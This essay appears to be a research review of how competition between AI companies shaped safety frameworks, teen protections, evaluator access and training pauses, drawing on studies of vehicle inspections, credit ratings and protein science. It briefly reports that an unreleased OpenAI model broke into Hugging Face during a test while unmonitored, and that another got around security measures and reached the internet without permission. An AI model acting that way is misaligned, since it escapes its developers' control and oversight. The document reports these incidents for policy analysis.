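OpenAI hasn't publicly acknowledged lowering its safeguards under the clause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. In August 2026, as its framework required, the company slowed its work on Astra and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules.

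OpenAI had another reason for caution. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, an indefinite hold on the largest planned run of that type, and new monitoring that adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical in September, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

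We can't learn much about the clause from these delays, because it applies only when a rival has a similarly dangerous model and weaker safeguards, and OpenAI didn't claim that any rival did. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework but didn't say whether the clause would stay.

Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen. It did delay its next model late in 2026, when it no longer had a general promise to pause. Rivals' safeguards may still have affected these decisions without any announcement, because a company can take them into account when it sets a threshold or estimates the baseline risk.

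### Is a promise that depends on rivals worth having?

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, and other defenders of the company argue that pausing alone could make the world less safe. A company that pauses prevents the harm its own next model would have done, but it doesn't slow its competitors. If they are less careful, the most capable models will then come from less careful companies. The company that paused also loses customers, researchers and influence over new laws, and can no longer study the most advanced models.

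Karnofsky also argues that rigid thresholds distorted people's judgement. If a test result can stop a launch, staff have a reason to argue about whether the model technically passed instead of asking how dangerous it is. They may also spend their time on whatever the policy requires, even if other work would reduce risk more. In a small example from its changelog, Anthropic found that repeating its main tests every three months made teams run tests frequently instead of improving them, so it changed the interval to six months in 2024.

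Defenders can add that Anthropic admitted it might not be able to do what it had planned, when it could have claimed to have kept its promise. It had never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable future models, so it could have defined them in a way that was easy to satisfy.

Critics argue that a promise a company drops under competitive pressure was never a real commitment. A promise to pause makes a difference only when the company would rather continue, and the main reason it would is to avoid losing ground to rivals. Anthropic reported that its ASL-3 safeguards had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but it removed the promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been much more burdensome. In Askell and colleagues' model, removing the promise probably lowers *p*, the probability that competitors assign to Anthropic keeping its next one, which gives them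 less reason to cooperate.

Williams and colleagues focus on the claim that matching a careless rival adds little risk. To know this, a company must show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own wouldn't matter much. Companies struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied ASL-3 protections without knowing whether the model needed them.

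The claim is also false for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose that each week one user in 100,000 asks for medical advice that could seriously hurt them if the chatbot answers badly. A careless chatbot with 10 million users gets 100 such questions and handles 60% of them safely. A careful one with 900 million users gets 9,000 and handles 99% safely. Together they give

40 + 90 = 130 harmful answers.

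If the larger company now drops to 90%, which is still far better than its rival, the total becomes

40 + 900 = 940,

or about seven times as many.

A determined terrorist is different, because one poorly safeguarded chatbot may be all that person needs. If everybody who wanted a biological weapon went to the most careless company, stricter safeguards elsewhere would achieve little. The frameworks mostly cover this kind of danger, so the defenders' argument is stronger for them than it would be for bad medical advice or conversations with suicidal teenagers. Stricter safeguards could still help, though, because some would-be attackers will use the chatbot they already have, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

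Williams and colleagues also worry about what happens when many companies have such clauses. One careless launch could lead several of them to lower their safeguards at once. Or each might accept a small increase in risk that looks harmless compared with its competitors' risks, and these increases could add up. The researchers point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

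OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above the careless rival's would slow such a decline. If two companies both followed it, neither could pull the other's safeguards down, because neither could go below the other. But a third company without the rule could weaken its own safeguards and so allow both to weaken theirs. On balance, the case against pausing alone is a reasonable argument for not promising unconditionally to stop indefinitely, but a much weaker argument for lowering a safeguard that a company already has and can maintain.

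### How have the promises changed?

These clauses are only a few sentences in long documents. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the frameworks to find out what happened to the rest. Zhu collected every retrievable public version from twelve developers, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had at least two labelled versions.

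Zhu looked for each commitment from an older version in the next one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change was material if it affected, for example, what a rule covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company. Replacing "we will" with "we may" would count, but correcting a typo wouldn't.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework's binding text. The table lists the larger revisions by companies with well-known chatbots. Its last column shows how many of the material changes, including additions, the company did not fully identify in its own account.

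| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
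| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account |

The 75% excludes additions. Of all the roughly 480 material changes, a little under half were weakenings, removals or moves. A new commitment may or may not make up for one that was removed, and the count weights a vague promise to publish something the same as a promise to stop training. So the study shows that existing promises mostly became weaker, but not that each framework as a whole became less strict.

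Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. If the account didn't mention the change at all, it was silent. If it mentioned only the general subject, for example by saying that testing rules had changed, the change was partly announced. Eight pairs had an account to check, with 392 material changes between them. Of these, 118 were silent and 134 partly announced, so

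- strict rate: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%
- lenient rate: 118 / 392 = 30%.

The 64% therefore includes many changes that readers would have had some warning of. By this strict measure, companies failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version omits the number and the dates. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, leaving only a clause under which it may arrange outside tests. It did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

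Anthropic did discuss its most important change in version 3.0, the move away from commitments it would keep whether or not rivals did the same. But Zhu found that Anthropic didn't mention removing a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. For five other revisions, Anthropic published marked-up copies that show every edit. Zhu left these out of the 64% because no change in them is hidden, so the figure excludes the most open revisions. It also excludes xAI's revisions, which were the least open, because xAI published no account of any of its changes.

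One weakness of the coding is that Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round and most of the checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the documents independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and what happened to the commitment, but less well on whether the company had announced the change. The agreement score on that question was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. On the same sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

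The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. There is no figure for comparable documents in other industries, so it's hard to say whether these rates are unusually high.

Zhu measured the direction and visibility of changes, not their causes, so the results don't show whether rivals prompted them. A company would get the same code whether it dropped a useless test, copied a rival's looser wording or gave in to its sales team. When changelogs leave out a retreat, that doesn't establish a motive either. Companies may be hiding it, or the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have just added.

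Other assessments score companies at one moment, so they are even less able to show a rival's influence. In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what 16 companies had disclosed about the voluntary commitments they made to the White House. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting models from theft, though a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks experts to grade AI companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

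In the 2025 assessment that Zhu builds on, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already in its competitors' frameworks.

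## Do rivals ever push one another to be stricter?

Anthropic hopes that companies will adopt one another's best safety practices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how this could happen (Amodei, 2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

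Amodei is well placed to know, but he also runs a company whose strategy depends on this claim, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice without caring much about it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, but until they noticed, they would still be pushed to be stricter.

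Claims of a race to the top need the same kinds of evidence as claims of a race to the bottom. Five episodes since 2023 may be examples of a race to the top, but in each one something other than a rival was also pushing companies to be stricter.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its framework on 19 September 2023. Five weeks later OpenAI announced that it was working on a similar one, which it published in December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks that month.

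Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before companies promised to do so at the Seoul summit. The summit explains most of the later frameworks better than a wish to keep up with Anthropic does, especially since four companies published within weeks of the deadline. Even so, several signatories missed the deadline.

Rivals may still have influenced one another indirectly. At the Seoul summit, governments asked companies to define thresholds at which a model would be dangerous and say what they would do if a model reached one. Three companies had already shown that this was possible, and without their example the governments might have asked for less. If so, Anthropic influenced Meta through the summit.

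The evidence that Anthropic directly influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the order of events and the similarity of the documents, but both companies had other reasons to write a framework. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the industry, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI may also have started work before it saw Anthropic's version, but it later copied at least some details, as the credits in its 2025 framework show.

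Companies copied the framework format more readily than they accepted demanding rules. Writing a framework takes some staff time and delays nothing until a model reaches a threshold. Most of the resulting frameworks scored poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. Anthropic itself later dropped the most demanding part of its framework, the promise to pause.

### Protections for teenagers

Between late 2024 and late 2026, three companies repeatedly tightened their rules for minors. Nearly every change came soon after a lawsuit, an investigation or a new law. If the companies had been competing to be the safest, each change should have followed a rival's.

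| When | What the company did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | Character.AI added self-harm warnings and a separate model for teenagers | Families in Florida and Texas sued it |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | Adam Raine's parents sued it, and the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about chatbots and children |
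| October 2025 | Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters | Reuters published Meta's internal rules, and the commission's inquiry covered Meta too |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s | California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators proposed banning companions for minors |
| January 2026 | Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers | A trial in New Mexico was days away |
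| August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued it |
| October 2026 | OpenAI announced limits on what teenagers can learn about weapons | Eight more states sued it |

Some of these links are very close. On the day the Raines' lawsuit became public, OpenAI said parental controls were coming. The link in the last row is looser. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless, and will give users of any age less detail about past attacks. The states' complaints are mostly about rushed releases and flattery, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for these limits.

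Three of the steps came within about ten weeks in autumn 2025. The companies may have been matching one another, but they had all received questions from the same regulator, which could also explain the timing.

Character.AI's ban is the most useful of these steps for telling the two explanations apart, because the company went further than its rivals. It acknowledged at the time that its new rules were in many ways more conservative than its peers', and its chief executive said he hoped they would set a standard. Meta did something similar two months later, but it had a trial coming up and described the withdrawal as temporary. OpenAI kept letting teenagers have open-ended conversations with ChatGPT, though this isn't a clear refusal to follow, since a general chatbot is a different product from a companion app. Still, no rival clearly followed Character.AI because of its example.

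The ban probably cost Character.AI less than it appeared to. The company said that fewer than 10% of its users were under 18, based on self-reported ages. It also faced lawsuits from several families, and settling them could cost more than losing teenagers who mostly paid nothing.

There is little public data on where those teenagers went. A Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers just before the ban found that 9% used Character.ai and 59% used ChatGPT, so many of those banned probably had another chatbot already. Those who moved to ChatGPT may have ended up with somewhat better safeguards, but the ban may have done very little to protect any who moved to a small companion app that no one had sued. Where they went also matters to Character.AI's rivals, because a company that picks up a competitor's banned teenagers gains users by being less strict.

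Another difficulty is that parents may not be able to tell whether a product is as strict as its maker announced. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and planned to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's Stricter Teen Mode Starts Rolling Out Today*). In October, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an unacceptable risk. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, said parents who believed the announcements would expect the chatbot to warn them if their child was in trouble, avoid acting like a friend, and help with learning instead of just doing the homework (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Testers found that it behaved much like the previous version of ChatGPT in all three respects, and Torney said parents would have no way of noticing.

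When one company offers a teen mode, competition could well lead others to offer one, because parents can easily see that it exists. Parents can't easily see whether it works, so a company that spends a year making its alerts reliable may win no more customers than one that only announces them, unless an organization like Common Sense Media tests both and parents hear about the results.

### When users moved to Claude

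In early 2026, Anthropic's strictness seems to have won it users. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February it lost its Pentagon contract, shortly after President Trump attacked it as a "Radical Left AI company". OpenAI announced its own deal the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on work worth up to $200 million.

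Users reacted overnight. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, an increase of 295%. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday, and by Monday it was the most popular on all phones. Sensor Tower's figures show its American downloads rising by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, so they had roughly doubled in two days:

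1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07.

These percentages make the movement look bigger than it was. ChatGPT had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. On Monday, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10%. Even if all of the new ones had abandoned ChatGPT, they would have made up only

10% × 1/60 ≈ 0.17%

of its mobile audience. ChatGPT's own daily users rose by 3% that day.

It is hard to say how long the effect lasted. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Some of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend clearly kept using it, but most of ChatGPT's users never left. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell below half that month and was lower still at the end of May, but its largest rival by far was Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute. In Zou's June survey, far more Americans still relied mainly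 on ChatGPT than on Claude. Claude had also been gaining attention before the dispute, partly because of a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked the idea of ads in chatbots.

We also don't know whether users were rewarding strictness itself. Some wanted limits on military AI, while others may have disliked Trump or admired a company that stood up to him. A rule against helping with everyday tasks such as spreadsheets would not have had the same appeal. The disputed safeguards also applied to a military customer, so people who switched to Claude gave up nothing they wanted a chatbot to do.

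OpenAI responded within days. It had already claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. On Monday 2 March, Sam Altman said OpenAI would add wording to its contract to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency couldn't use the service without a further change. He admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

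This is better evidence of upward pressure than the sequence of teen protections, because OpenAI compared its safeguards with a named rival's and then strengthened them while users were leaving for that rival. No court or new law required the change. But pressure from OpenAI's own employees is another plausible cause. Hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and losing researchers would probably have hurt OpenAI more than losing 0.17% of its mobile users.

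Anthropic, however, lost a large customer, the Pentagon, for being strict, and a rival took the business the same day. A company with mostly government customers might reasonably have concluded that it should loosen its rules.

### Outside evaluators

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the companies slow down. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

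On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to giving a team of outside evaluators access like that of employees. The evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found.

Altman replied the same day. He agreed with Amodei by name, called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Over nine hours, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

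Altman's statement links a stricter rule to a rival more clearly than any other public statement in these cases. He named the competitor and promised to copy its practice. He also said OpenAI had been discussing its pace for weeks, so Amodei may have affected the timing more than the decision.

The two companies' next steps were less impressive. In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic kept the power to make them remove some sensitive findings from their reports (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't given them employee-like access. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, is sending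 six people for four months. It can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, but not merely because a finding makes OpenAI look bad.

OpenAI also gave a different reason for the agreements, saying they met its commitments under a White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Six companies had signed the accord in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

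Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the accord, so the accord can't explain the promise, but it may explain why OpenAI carried out part of it. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's idea may have reached its rivals partly through the government, much as its safety framework may have in Seoul.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, each time after one of its own models acted outside its control. The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI would have had the same reasons to pause if it had no competitors.

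Anthropic's delay is more interesting because the company had no incident of its own to explain it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, says the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. It also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

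A rival influenced Anthropic through an accident rather than by being stricter. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argued that every company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Companies can therefore become more careful by learning from a competitor's accident, a pattern that doesn't quite fit either a race to the top or a race to the bottom.

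Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a less flattering explanation: Anthropic was already winning. A leader has an obvious interest in persuading everyone else to slow down. This explains Amodei's call for industry-wide limits better than it explains the delay, since a leader that delays only its own model gives up part of its lead. Still, a company that is ahead can more easily accept a six-week delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful.

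No rival is known to have delayed its own training in response. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay later the same day proposing industry-wide safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz mentions no new pause. Only a few days have passed, and OpenAI had lost time of its own in the autumn, so it is too early to say that nobody will follow. It is also legally unclear how far competitors may coordinate a slowdown.

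Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be ruinous. The products Anthropic already sold were unaffected.

The safety benefit may be small too. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but argues that it doesn't go far enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The waiting period may not delay progress much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models AI progress and estimates that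 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, much longer than the wait Anthropic has adopted.

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic's strategy requires it to keep building better models, because it can pull rivals towards its safety practices most strongly when it has one of the best. This gives its rivals a reason to hurry as well. The trade may be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety practices are good enough, but otherwise it may have sped up the race in return for safeguards that don't work.

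### When does strictness spread?

Strict rules seem to spread most easily between companies when following them does little to delay products, as with publishing a framework or inviting evaluators. A company that pauses loses time, and if a rival keeps going, it loses more ground every week. The company in second place has even less reason to match a leader's delay, because the delay is its chance to catch up.

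It also helps if people can see what a company's rule is and whether it works. Users could read about OpenAI's Pentagon contract over a weekend, and OpenAI changed it on Monday, but they couldn't see whether the alerts in ChatGPT for Teens worked. Employees and recruits can see much more than customers, which may be why Amodei emphasises recruiting. A researcher with offers from two companies can ask each how long it tested its last model, and may turn one down because of the answer.

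When neither condition holds, lawsuits and regulators have been more effective than rivals. They can penalize a company for lacking a safeguard even if its customers never notice. They can also put pressure on several competitors at once, so a company that tightens its rules is less likely to lose users to one that doesn't.

There is much less internal evidence of a race to the top than of a race to the bottom. Google's slides and OpenAI's "code orange" message connected competition with quicker reviews or worries about a safer product. No comparable document has become public in which a manager proposes a safeguard because a rival has one. Such documents may be rare, or they may just be less likely to surface. Most internal documents become public because a journalist or a plaintiff is looking for wrongdoing, and neither has much reason to publish a memo about copying a competitor's parental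 controls.

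## What do experiments and other industries show?

The case histories can't show what an AI company would have done without rivals, because every company in them had competitors, and most had the same ones. Even a memo proposing to copy a rival's safeguard wouldn't show this. In other industries, researchers can compare places where firms face many rivals with places where they face few or none. They can also set up a race in an experiment. These studies provide comparisons that the chatbot market lacks, but none of them is about chatbots.

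### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play as companies in a technological race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

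Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules make a little cheating very attractive. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 units. A player who chooses unsafe just once wins outright, and even in the 90% group the chance of a setback is only 90% × 1/9 = 10%. The expected payoff is

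(10.4 + 100) × 0.9 ≈ 99 units.

The researchers preregistered two predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who liked gambling to choose unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. They chose it 64% of the time in a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing how the first players behaved.

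Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe after their opponent had. Among players whose own last choice was safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607; e^0.607 ≈ 1.8), which would raise an even chance to about 65%.

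Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices. The pattern didn't hold for players who had just chosen unsafe themselves.

Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction. If researchers test twenty relationships and none is real, about one will still look significant by chance on average. The effect of the opponent's choice is strong enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its size depends on the method. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the coefficient was only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it narrowly missed significance.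 The opponents' choices also were not randomly assigned, so two players may have grown bolder together for some other reason.

Paid volunteers are also a poor stand-in for AI companies. They had about twenty minutes to earn a few pounds, with no lawyers, customers or worried colleagues. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant had an opponent, so the experiment can't show how often people would choose the unsafe option without one. But the experiment suggests that people match an opponent's risk-taking when speed decides who wins, as the race models assume.

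### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, they found that each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so the increase is equivalent to roughly one in every 80 failures becoming a pass.

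The study has a good comparison group in garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. This makes it unlikely that mechanics in crowded areas were simply teaching one another tricks. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate.

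Garages were most lenient where they had the most to gain. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Competition made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to take their business elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't be certain competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

In Chile, the government decides how many vehicle inspection firms each local market has. Barahona, Montero and Skorin studied more than 50 of these markets in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (2026). About half had a single firm, and the government added a competitor in 13 of the markets. The researchers used over 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same firms and vehicles before and after. A rival's arrival raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage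 points. For the emissions check alone, the rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms failed about half as many cars.

Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%. Some of the increase could have come from heavier traffic, because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing. Road accidents didn't increase, although firms had become more lenient about safety faults too. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who learn about bad brakes get them repaired even if the car passes. A driver has much less reason to pay for a repair that only makes the air cleaner for others.

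Most of the leniency appeared when a firm got its first rival, and further rivals added little. This may be why the New York effect is so small, since most drivers there already had several garages to choose from. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they found virtually no effect, despite clear signs of cheating there. Comparing AI companies that have five rivals with those that have six might likewise show no effect, even if competition had already loosened every company's rules.

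Firms in Chile also began passing more cars at least six months before the new rival opened. They knew it was coming and may have wanted a reputation for easy tests by the time drivers had a choice. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model likewise responds before its rival has acted.

Stricter rules don't necessarily solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* studied a state that lowered its limits on car emissions. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. The cars can't have become cleaner that quickly, so inspectors had probably manipulated the tests.

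### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on it pay nothing. S&P and Moody's long dominated this business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

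*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. The older agencies' ratings rose more where Fitch gained more share. A fairly typical gain of 14 percentage points went with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The rise was larger for companies with more debt, which care more about their ratings.

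The ratings also became less useful. Agencies classify companies as investment grade, which is safer, or speculative grade, which is riskier. In industries where Fitch had a small share, S&P's speculative companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as its investment-grade ones, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch had a large share, which suggests that defaults there weren't simply harder to predict.

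*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the main result and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's own estimate for company ratings was smaller and only weakly significant when they compared each company with itself over time. Their study also leaves out the mortgage securities whose ratings failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis.

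Companies don't always become more lenient when a lenient newcomer enters their market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS did, even though DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to win business. The established agencies may have decided to protect their reputations rather than match DBRS's leniency.

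Becker and Milbourn think competition makes a good reputation less valuable to a rating agency. An agency that expects large profits for decades will protect its reputation, but competition shrinks those profits. Mistakes also take years to show, because a bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years. They contrast this with share analysts, whose work improved with competition, according to another study. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether they were right. Competition doesn't always make ratings worse, since insurers' ratings also improved when a second agency entered that market.

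### Scientists in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to design drugs. Several teams may work on the same protein in secret, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how this competition affects the quality of the work, using a public database that records when each team finished and how well its model fits the experimental data.

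Hill and Stein first estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone solved it. Important proteins attracted more races, and scientists finished them over two months faster and to a lower standard. But important proteins might also be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. The drop in quality was smaller in those groups. From the difference, they estimated that competition made scientists finish the most promising proteins four months sooner than the least promising ones, with quality about 0.4 standard deviations lower.

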